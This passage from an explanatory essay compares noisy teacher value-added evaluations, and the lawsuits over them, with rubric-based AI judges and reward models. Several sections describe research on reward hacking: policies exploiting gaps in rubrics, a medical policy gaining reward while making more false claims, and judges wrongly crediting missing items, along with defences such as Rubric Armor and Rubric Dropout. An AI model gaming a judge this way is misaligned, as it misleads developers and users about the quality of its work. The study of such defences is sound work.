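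Classroom observations are also noisy. In a MET study of 67 teachers in one Florida district, a rating of one lesson by the teacher's own administrator had a reliability of 0.51. Adding a second lesson rated by the same administrator raised it to 0.58, and adding one rated by a different administrator raised it to 0.67. By the same logic, adding a second AI judge should help more than running the first one again. Administrators also rated their own teachers somewhat higher than outside administrators did, though both groups ranked the teachers similarly.

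Which students a teacher has can bias observations as well. A 2025 article in Kappan, an education magazine, reports that among equally effective teachers, observers tend to give lower ratings to those who have more students with special learning needs. If value-added scores are also too low for these teachers, the two measures will agree and appear to confirm each other.

The rule for combining measures also matters. An average lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another, but a district can require a pass on every measure. A teacher with a 90% chance of passing each of three measures has a 73% chance of passing all three, if the errors are independent. *Combining Multiple Performance Measures*, by researchers at the American Institutes for Research, found that three common ways of combining ratings all introduce error or bias that the separate measures didn't have.

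AI rubrics usually use a weighted average. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy could therefore earn more reward while making more false claims, because the extra facts in its long answers outweighed the errors. A developer could prevent this by making accuracy a requirement, but would then reject good responses whenever the judge wrongly flagged a mistake.

### Which benchmark items should count most

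Most AI benchmarks give every question the same weight. Haupt and colleagues extend their model of developers' effort to ask what the weights should be if developers respond to them. For a single item with weight *v*, the benefit to society is

$$W(v)=m\,w\,v-\tfrac12 m v^2-\tfrac12 r s v^2,\qquad\text{which is highest at}\qquad v^*=\frac{m}{m+rs}\,w$$

Here *w* is the value of improving on the item, and *m* is its improvability, or how far the score rises for each unit of weight. *s* is the variance of the score, and *r* is how much the developer dislikes risk. The first term of *W* is the value of the improvement. The second subtracts for the effort, and the third subtracts for the risk that the effort won't show up in the score.

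The fraction has the same form as the shrinkage formula. If *m* and *rs* are equal, the item's weight is half its value. Noise reduces the weight only because the developer dislikes risk, so if *r* is zero, the weight equals the item's value.

Haupt and colleagues estimated value, improvability and variance separately for questions from several well-known benchmarks. Fine-tuning on examples was the cheapest way to improve half of the questions. Pretraining was the cheapest way to improve another 14%, at about 29 times the cost. Weighting the questions equally would therefore push developers towards whatever fine-tuning can fix. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, was about three times as noisy as the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU after allowing for difficulty.

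The paper found mathematics questions less valuable than general-knowledge ones, but it defined value by what workers had said they wanted from AI, and it used a language model to match the questions to types of work. The estimates also come from small models, and the paper doesn't propose a final set of weights.

A more serious weakness of the formula as a defence against gaming is that it counts a higher score on an item as real improvement. If developers can raise the score with little effort by coaching a model on the item's quirks, the formula treats the item as highly improvable and gives it more weight. Before using the formula, a benchmark's designer would need evidence that gains on an item carry over to other tests.

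### Repairing a rubric or hiding parts of it

Language models can search for gaps in rubrics. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one AI agent writes bad responses that satisfy every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch them. For example, a response that named Paris as the capital of France but put it in Asia got full marks under a rubric that checked only whether the capital was correct.

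After up to seven rounds of this, the rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of comparisons, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model had written in one go. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, the same language model wrote the attacks, confirmed that they were bad and repaired the rubric, so a flaw it can't recognise will survive every round.

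Yang and colleagues tested a remedy called Rubric Dropout on policies trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At each training step, it removes a random share of the criteria from the reward, usually about 30% or 50%, without changing the criteria themselves. The same remaining criteria apply to all 16 responses to a prompt, so the rewards stay comparable.

Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on one heavily weighted criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both leads average 2 points. But the standard deviation is 2 points for the lead that depends on one criterion and 1 point for the broader lead. Dropout therefore adds more noise to the updates that reward a narrow trick. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

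The table gives the percentage scores from the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Medical: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

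Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the largest policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peaks differed less. Without and with dropout, they were 67.5 and 69.8 for science and 31.2 and 31.5 for medicine. A developer who tracks a reference score and keeps the best saved copy of the policy would therefore gain less from dropout than the table suggests.

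Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. So did giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most, which may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately. If a rubric states the same requirement twice, dropping each criterion independently with 50% probability removes both copies only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the policy can still earn the reward from a remaining copy.

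Dropout is like drawing each year's school test from a fixed bank of questions, where a school could still drill the whole bank. Every rubric criterion it removes eventually comes back, and on average it scales all the responses' leads by the same factor, so a trick that works on most criteria is still rewarded. School systems instead write new questions each year. This makes last year's answers useless, although schools can still practise the format and skip topics that never come up. New questions also add some noise, because a teacher may happen to be better at teaching this year's questions. The closest equivalent in AI training would be to write new criteria as training goes on.

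### Auditing a judge

To check a rubric, a developer needs a score that isn't used in training. A reference judge can provide one, but only until the developer uses its scores to make choices. A developer who tries 50 rubrics and keeps the one with the highest reference score is partly selecting for the reference judge's errors. The final check then requires a different judge or human reviewers.

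People can grade a random sample while an AI judge grades everything. If *A* is the judge's grade and *H* the human one, the corrected average is

$$\operatorname{mean}(A)_{\text{all}}+\operatorname{mean}(H-A)_{\text{sample}}$$

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 responses, and people check a random 400. They find that the judge wrongly passed 13% of the sample and wrongly failed 1%, so the corrected pass rate is 68%. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 if the developer had used only the 400 human grades. The correction assumes the human grades are right, and it doesn't show which of the other 9,600 grades are wrong. The MET project suggested a similar check for schools, in which outside observers rate a sample of teachers to detect bias in the ratings given by the teachers' own administrators.

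A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate but will usually miss a rare exploit, such as the imaginary bug that affected one response in 10,000. Auditors should therefore also read the highest-scoring responses, and keep those results separate from the random sample because they aren't representative.

Zhu recommends reporting the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection for each line of the checklist as well as overall. The judge in Zhu's experiment credited 10.4% of missing items and rejected 0.1% of those present, so a pass mark based on its grades would let too many answers through. Yang and colleagues' training judge also leaned towards acceptance. Late in medical training without dropout, it credited about 40% of all criteria when the reference judge did not, while the opposite disagreement never exceeded 3.1%.

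A developer can use the error rate for each checklist item to see which items to rewrite, but estimating these rates takes many more labels. Zhu wrote 14 answers to each question, and a typical item was missing from about six of them. Wrongly crediting one of those six answers with the item would change its error rate by about 17 percentage points.

### Houston's secret scores

Audits help the organisation that uses a score, but a teacher with a wrong score needs a way to challenge it. From 2011–12 to 2015–16, value-added scores were a significant part of teachers' evaluations in Houston, and the district could dismiss teachers because of them. Education Week reports that the vendor's method was secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could see how the vendor had calculated a score or verify it. A 2016 article in Kappan reports that 221 teachers were dismissed for low value-added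 scores. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, who co-wrote the article, had also been an expert witness against New Mexico's evaluation system, according to *Let the Lawsuits Begin Victory Against VAM in New Mexico* (Ravitch, 2015).

The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014, and a federal magistrate judge, Smith (2017), ruled in May 2017 in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*. The teachers relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires due process before a government body takes away someone's property, including a protected job.

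The district had asked Judge Smith to reject the teachers' claims without a trial. Smith allowed their procedural due process claim to go to trial. In that claim, the teachers argued that they had no meaningful way to check scores that could lead to their dismissal. Smith rejected their other constitutional claims, including the claim that using the scores was irrational, and didn't hold that value-added scores were too inaccurate to use. A federal court in Tennessee had already upheld that state's value-added scores as a blunt but permissible tool, according to the case summary in Midpage's *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

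The Houston case was settled before trial in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The AFT, a national teachers' union, said this ended the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

Even if the formula had been published, a teacher could not have reproduced her score from it alone, because the score compares her students with everyone else's. She would also have needed other teachers' data, or somebody independent with access to it. Correcting an error in one class's records could also change other teachers' scores. A teacher can check some of the inputs herself, though, and the MET project recommends letting teachers correct errors in the list of students whose results count towards their scores.

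### New Mexico's inconsistent ratings

In December 2015, New Mexico judge David Thomson temporarily barred the state from attaching consequences to its teacher ratings, so teachers could not lose their licences for low ratings or get merit raises for high ones. According to a news report that Big Education Ape (2015) reposted, Thomson found that the system appeared not to meet the law's requirement that it be objective and uniform. NM Political Report's *APS Halts Teacher Punishments Tied to Test Scores* estimated that the pause affected more than 1,500 teachers in Albuquerque alone.

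*New Mexico Court Halts Schools' Use of Teacher Evaluation System* (Sawchuk, 2015) quotes Thomson calling the system "a Beta test where the teachers bear the burden" and "cafeteria-style". Districts could combine different components, and only some counted teachers' attendance.

This preliminary injunction didn't finally decide whether the system was lawful, but it shifted the burden of proof to the state. NEPC's *New Mexico Loses Major Education Finance Lawsuit* reports that the consequences would stay suspended until the state could show that the system was reliable, valid, fair and uniform. In a separate lawsuit, another union argued that the state's education secretary had usurped the authority of local districts. KRWG's *NEA New Mexico Wins First Round in Lawsuit Over Teacher Evaluations* (2015) reports that a judge refused to dismiss that case.

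Individual teachers have won too. According to the 2016 Kappan article, New York teacher Sheri Lederman sued after her growth score fell from 14 out of 20 to 1 in a year, and the state had to withdraw the rating.

AI evaluations can have the same faults as the teacher evaluations in the Houston case, where scoring was secret, and the New Mexico case, where it was inconsistent. For example, a leaderboard might use a secret judge, or it might publish everything but grade each company's model with a different prompt.

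### What to publish and what to hide

A developer whose model drops down a leaderboard has good reason to check the score, as does a hospital choosing between models, even though an AI policy itself has no job to lose and no claim to due process. To rerun a verdict, they need the response, the rubric, the exact prompt, the judge's version and temperature, and the settings that extract the answer, which changed many of the verdicts in Xin's audit. If the judge is a commercial model that its maker has since withdrawn, nobody can rerun the verdict, and users are in much the same position as Houston's teachers.

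The main argument against disclosure is that it makes the score easier to game. How much easier depends on who is gaming it. Hiding a rubric from a policy in training achieves little, because the policy can learn the judge's weaknesses from the rewards alone. It is more useful to hide a benchmark's questions from developers, who could otherwise train on them.

Teachers know which topics a test covers and how examiners mark it, but they don't see next year's questions. The owner of a benchmark could likewise publish the grading method, keep the current questions private, and release old ones after replacing them. If a developer disputes a mark on a private question, the owner could reveal that question and retire it, or ask an independent auditor to rule on it. Houston's secrecy about its formula protected a company's product. It did little to stop teachers from teaching to the state test,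 since they already knew what the test covered, so it didn't have the justification that keeping benchmark questions private has.

Detailed error rates are harder to publish safely, because a list of the checklist lines that a judge most often gets wrong would help anyone trying to fool it. A developer could publish the overall rates immediately and the detailed ones after rewriting those lines.

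Appeals can introduce their own bias, because people contest marks that are too low much more often than marks that are too high. If a benchmark's owner corrects only disputed marks, scores will rise over time, most of all for the companies that can afford to check every answer. The owner can limit this by also rechecking a random sample of undisputed marks.

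## Whether a noisy score is worth using

An appeal can correct one teacher's score, but it doesn't settle whether districts should use such scores to dismiss teachers. Critics and defenders of value-added scores mostly accept similar estimates of the noise, but they disagree about how much noise is acceptable and what districts would do without the scores.

### The case against high stakes

Critics argue that districts shouldn't attach serious consequences to value-added scores, because the scores put many teachers in the wrong category and these mistakes are harmful or unfair.

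Whether the premise about errors is true depends on which errors count. Suppose a district has 1,000 teachers and wants to identify the weakest 50. With three years of scores, at the earlier example's reliability of 0.77, about 30 of the 50 lowest scorers will truly be among the weakest 50, an error rate of 40%. But most of the other 20 will still be well below average, and each of the 50 has less than a one in a thousand chance of being truly above average. With one year of scores, only about 21 of the 50 will belong in the group, and about one will be truly above average. Any lasting bias would add to these errors.

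The premise about harm and unfairness combines two complaints. The harm is that a wrongly dismissed teacher loses her income and her school may lose a decent teacher, and a district can weigh that against the benefits. Unfairness is harder to weigh this way, because a teacher who lost her job through an unlucky class still has a complaint even if students across the district are better off.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone, because every method of choosing whom to dismiss makes some mistakes. Critics also need to argue that value-added makes more mistakes than the alternative, or worse ones. The mistakes in Houston's secret scores may have been worse, because a teacher can dispute a principal's written reasons but not a number that nobody can check.

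### The alternatives also make mistakes

Defenders of value-added reply that districts were already misjudging teachers. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) reports that before the reforms, evaluations were infrequent and perfunctory, and nearly every teacher received a satisfactory rating.

In the district of 1,000 teachers, a system that passes everyone misses all 50 of the weakest. A system that flags the 50 lowest three-year scores misses 20 of them and wrongly flags 20 others. That is 40 mistakes instead of 50, which is a small improvement if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

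Let *B* be the benefit of replacing a teacher who belongs in the weakest 50, and *H* the harm of replacing one who doesn't. Dismissing the 50 lowest scorers is worthwhile if

$$30B>20H$$

or if *B* is more than two-thirds of *H*. With one year of scores, *B* would have to be about 1.4 times *H*. Someone who thinks a wrongful dismissal is twice as bad as keeping a very weak teacher should therefore reject both policies, without disputing any of the statistics. (The calculation is slightly unfair to the scores, because students would usually gain from replacing the 60th-weakest teacher too.)

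Defenders also point out that other measures are noisy. In the MET project's Florida study, an administrator's rating of one lesson was about as reliable as one year of value-added scores in the example. Some researchers compare value-added scores to baseball players' batting averages (Sawchuk 2014, *‘Value Added’ Data Need Careful Analysis, Consideration, Statisticians’ Group Says*). This comparison shows that employers tolerate such noise, but not that they should, or that teachers should accept the same risk for much lower pay.

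### The statisticians' statement

Opponents of value-added often cite the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014). The association warned that the scores have large standard errors even with several years of data, and rankings based on them are unstable. It asked districts to publish the margin of error with every score. Drawing on industrial quality control, it also warned that reacting to random variation can make a system more variable. For example, a principal who reshuffles classes after each year's scores may add disruption without improving anything.

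The statement's most quoted figure is that teachers account for between 1% and 14% of the variability in test scores. The association added that this doesn't mean teachers have little effect. In the running example, true teacher effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, so they account for only about 2% of the variance in students' scores. But moving a child from an average teacher to one two standard deviations better would raise the child's score by 0.30, which is a lot for one year.

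The American Statistical Association (ASA) wrote that it did not mean to "promote or condemn specific uses of VAM" (value-added models). The Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* therefore rejects the claim that the ASA wanted no role for value-added in accountability. The next year, AERA (2015), the main American association of education researchers, issued its own warning about the scores' technical limits. AERA quotes a Washington Post report that the ASA had also "cautioned against using value-added scores to make personnel decisions". The report overstates the ASA's position, since the ASA asked for care in such decisions and left the choice to others.

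The experiments that tested value-added scores took place in districts where little depended on the scores. The statisticians' most important caution was that the results might not hold once districts used the scores for tenure, pay or dismissal.

### Students' lives as adults

If value-added measured only skill at preparing children for tests, even a perfectly precise score would be of little use. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) tested whether it measures only that skill by linking the school records of about a million children to their later tax records. They compared children with similar earlier test results and backgrounds whose teachers had different value-added scores.

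Having a teacher one standard deviation better for a single year raised the chance of attending college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37%. It also raised earnings at age 28 by 1.3%. The students were less likely to have children as teenagers and more likely to save for retirement. If the 1.3% gain lasted a whole career, each student would earn about $39,000 more in total, which is worth about $7,000 at age 12 after discounting.

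The effect on test scores faded quickly in later grades, but the effect on earnings was about as large as one would predict from the original test-score gain. Nobody has fully explained this pattern, although studies of early childhood programmes have found something similar.

The evidence for an effect on college attendance is stronger than the evidence for an effect on earnings. Chetty and colleagues repeated the analysis using changes in a school's staff, as in their study of forecast bias, and got almost the same effect on attendance, 0.86 percentage points. For earnings, this method was too imprecise to help, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of $581 a year to a gain of $665, nearly twice the main estimate. The earnings result therefore depends on assuming that the controls accounted for all relevant differences between the children. The lifetime figure also depends on extrapolating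 from age 28.

Rothstein disputed the staff-change method of Chetty and colleagues. He also thought the long-run results depended too much on the choice of controls to support strong conclusions.

### The price of noise

Chetty and colleagues also used their estimates to calculate the cost of noise in money. They calculated what students would gain if a district replaced the lowest-scoring 5% of teachers with average ones. They measured the gains as the increase in the present value of lifetime earnings for one class in the year after the replacement.

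| Information about teachers | Gain per class |
|---|---|
| One year of scores | $226,000 |
| Three years of scores | $266,000 |
| Ten years of scores | $279,000 |
| Their true current effects | $407,000 |

With three years of data, noise and changes in teachers' performance therefore reduce the possible gain by about a third. Judged by students' earnings alone, waiting for a fourth year of scores to reduce the noise is not worthwhile, because it would add only $4,000 to the gain per class, while the year's delay would cost the $266,000.

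Teachers would want higher pay for a riskier job. Rothstein estimated that such a policy would require raising salaries by 1.4%, or about $700 a year for each teacher in the district. Chetty and colleagues put the average benefit at more than ten times that. The extra pay would compensate teachers as a group for the risk, but it would do little for a teacher who loses a career because of bad luck.

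The calculation assumes that the scores would predict adult outcomes as well after a district started dismissing teachers as they did before. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating their study in a district that uses value-added to evaluate teachers. Even in their low-stakes data, some teachers with unusually high scores had results that looked like test manipulation.

The estimates favour dismissals over retention bonuses. An $1,800 bonus for an excellent teacher who stays for a fourth year would produce an expected benefit of only $3,180, because the district would pay about 60 teachers who would have stayed anyway for each one it persuaded.

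### Evaluation in Washington, DC

Washington, DC came closest to putting such a policy into practice. Its IMPACT system, which began in 2009, combined test-based measures with observations by administrators and expert teachers. The district dismissed teachers with low ratings and paid large bonuses to those with high ones.

In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015), Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff studied teachers close to the rating thresholds. Near the threshold for "effective", only teachers below the line faced dismissal if their ratings didn't improve within a year. Teachers a point or two apart differ mainly by luck, so noise in the ratings effectively assigned the threat at random. Dee and Wyckoff could therefore measure the cutoff's effect by comparing teachers on either side of it, although the same noise can make the cutoff seem unfair to those teachers.

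The threat of dismissal raised the share of teachers who left voluntarily by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. The ratings of those who stayed rose by 0.27 standard deviations. At a higher threshold, the prospect of a large pay rise improved ratings by 0.24 standard deviations.

The result for teachers who stayed is less certain than the result for departures, because the threat affected who stayed. The study also measured improvement with the same ratings that determined rewards and penalties, so some of the gain could come from teachers learning how to earn a high rating. Bleiberg and colleagues cite later studies finding that the district also benefited from replacing the teachers who left.

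### Forty-four states

Most states that reformed teacher evaluation saw much less benefit. Bleiberg and colleagues studied 44 states that began reforms in different years between 2012 and 2017. They checked whether district test results improved after each state began its reforms, compared with results in states that had not yet started and six that never did. The results covered mathematics and English in grades 3 to 8 from 2009 to 2018.

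The study found no effect on average. It ruled out gains larger than 0.015 standard deviations of student scores in mathematics and 0.009 in English, and increases of more than 1 percentage point in high-school graduation or college enrolment. Results on a low-stakes national test also showed no effect, so it is unlikely that poor state tests hid a real gain. States with more rigorous designs did no better.

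This is strong evidence against the reforms as states carried them out, but weak evidence about whether value-added scores are too noisy. Fewer than 1% of teachers nationally received an unsatisfactory rating under the new systems, and dismissals were rare. Simulations of dismissing 10% to 20% of new teachers for low value-added had predicted gains of 0.01 to 0.02. Bleiberg and colleagues consider their results precise enough to rule out those predictions, but the mathematics results are not quite that precise. More importantly, almost no state tried the simulated policy.

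The reforms also had drawbacks. Bleiberg and colleagues put spending on evaluation at roughly $2 billion a year and cite an estimate that the new systems could take 19 days of an administrator's year. Teachers became less satisfied with their jobs and felt less secure, and their pay didn't rise to make up for it.

### Design or implementation

Wyckoff's 2026 review, *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?*, reports real gains from teacher evaluation in Cincinnati, Dallas, Chicago and Washington. The disappointments include the 44 state systems, Houston, and a heavily funded demonstration at seven carefully chosen sites. The review attributes the failures to implementation rather than design.

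Some of the successes provide little evidence about value-added. According to Bleiberg and colleagues, Cincinnati's programme, which relied on observations by principals and expert teachers, improved mathematics but not English. In Chicago, the first schools to adopt the new system improved in English, but those that joined a year later improved in neither subject.

Bleiberg and colleagues found gains of about 0.09 in mathematics and 0.07 in English for six exemplary systems, including those of Washington, Dallas and Tennessee. But the organisation that selected the six did so partly because their results were improving, so some of the gain may be another case of the optimizer's curse.

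An opinion piece in Education Week (2023) rejects the distinction between design and implementation, arguing that only what happens in real schools matters. This is a fair point for a state deciding whether to copy Washington. If a policy works only with expert observers, large bonuses and a district willing to dismiss people, those conditions are part of the policy. The distinction still matters for judging the scores, because a state that gave nearly everyone a good rating would have gained little from even a perfect measure.

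The Shanker Institute's *Why Teacher Evaluation Reform Is Not A Failure* argues that researchers spent much of their effort on technical details, such as how much weight to give each measure, and too little on whether teachers and principals would support the system.

### Tennessee's gains

Tennessee introduced its annual ratings and tougher tenure rules together in the 2011–12 school year. New teachers had to clear a cutoff in years four and five that excluded roughly the bottom third of scores. Teachers who already had tenure received the new ratings but didn't face the new rules.

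Taylor compared how much teachers' value-added improved with experience before and after the change. After the change, it rose by an extra 4.7% of a standard deviation of student test scores for teachers in their first three years, and by an extra 2.4% for tenured teachers in years four to seven. Taylor attributes the difference between the two groups, 2.3% of a standard deviation, to the tenure rules and the remaining 2.4% to the new evaluations.

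The timing helps to explain these gains. *Employee evaluation and skill investments* (Taylor, 2024) reports that the younger teachers had already improved before their scores counted towards tenure. They kept the improvement in their sixth year, after most of them had earned tenure. If they had only been working harder to get tenure, they should have slipped back. The tenure rules had little or no effect on who left, so the gains came from the same teachers improving.

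But these gains are in value-added, which was also part of the target. Observations usually made up half of a teacher's rating, and the state's value-added score and other achievement measures made up the other half (Tennessee Education Research Alliance, 2023). Random error can't explain the gains, because it should average out over so many teachers. Coaching students for the test could explain at least part of them. A teacher who learns in her second year which topics come up most on the state test can keep using that knowledge after she has tenure, so gains from coaching would have much the same timing as gains from better teaching.

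Taylor's estimate that the full gain is worth about $2,000 in lifetime earnings per student doesn't solve this problem, because it appears to convert test scores into money at a rate from earlier research. Chetty and colleagues' figures, from a low-stakes district, give a similar answer. If coaching produced part of Tennessee's gain, that rate would overstate the gain's value.

When teachers have a reason to raise their value-added scores, a gain in those scores therefore can't show that value-added is a good measure. Guthrie, Hernández and Grissom (2021), in *Teacher Evaluation in Tennessee*, report that student achievement rose more than expected after the reform. This is encouraging, but a convincing test would use an outcome that teachers weren't trying to raise. The eighth-graders of 2012 are now about 28, so researchers could repeat Chetty and colleagues' study with them.

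### A perfect scorer that teaches slowly

An accurate reward model can also be of little use. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good response or a bad one. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the pair correctly, so both are 100% accurate. But the training algorithm adjusts the policy in proportion to how far each reward is from the average. That distance is 0.50 with the first reward model and 0.01 with the second, so the policy starts learning 50 times more slowly from the second.

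The general result concerns reward variance, the variance of the rewards across the responses that the policy is likely to write. If *V* is its average over the training prompts, the time needed to raise quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. An inaccurate reward model can be much faster if it gives a very high reward to one excellent response. The policy quickly learns to write that response, and it hardly matters that the reward model ranks all the others wrongly.

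The same paper tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several sources of reward. A separate reward model supplied the "true" reward. One source kept the true ranking of responses but shrank the differences between their rewards.

| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
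| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True ranking, squeezed differences | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. But with longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could decline.

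High variance isn't enough without accuracy. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate. Adding random numbers to every reward would also raise the variance without giving the policy any useful information. After one pass through the data, the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the gain in true quality, compared with 0.83 for variance alone. These correlations are only illustrative, because there were so few reward sources and one was deliberately distorted.

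The best reward model also depends on the policy. If a reward model separates only excellent responses from good ones, a weak policy that writes neither will learn almost nothing from it, while a strong policy may learn a lot. For best-of-*n*, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the ranking matters. A developer might therefore be right to use one reward model for training and another for choosing responses.

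Value-added scores can help a district find very weak teachers even if they are nearly worthless for ranking the middle half. They are more useful to a district that would otherwise rate every teacher satisfactory than to one that would otherwise rely on careful observations.

### Stakes and second chances

A noisy score is easiest to justify when a mistake does little harm and the district can correct it. In Sawchuk's account, some researchers wanted to use value-added only as an informal check on other evaluations. In the running example, a district that sent an expert observer to the lowest-scoring fifth of teachers after one year would reach about 80% of those who are truly in the weakest 5%. Most of the teachers visited wouldn't be in that group, but the only harm to them would be an extra visit.

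High stakes are easier to accept when the decision can be reversed. A Tennessee teacher who misses the tenure cutoff because of an unlucky year lacks job security but can keep working. Dismissal is much harder to undo, which is a reason to require more evidence. An average teacher in the example has about a 1 in 120 chance of scoring in the bottom 5% in any one year, but only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of doing so two years running. Requiring two such years would protect average teachers, but it would also lower the chance of identifying a teacher who is truly two standard deviations below average from 39% to 15%.

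A single reward matters very little to an AI developer, but a whole training run can matter a lot if an error keeps recurring. While the model stays private, the developer can reverse even a bad run by going back to an earlier copy. Publicly releasing the model's parameters is irreversible, as is harm to a patient who follows the model's bad advice.

A developer can also wait for more data with less harm than a school can. A district that wants another year of scores must leave a possibly weak teacher with another class of children, whereas a developer can often get another few thousand judgements in a day. A developer therefore has much less excuse for basing an irreversible decision on a noisy score.
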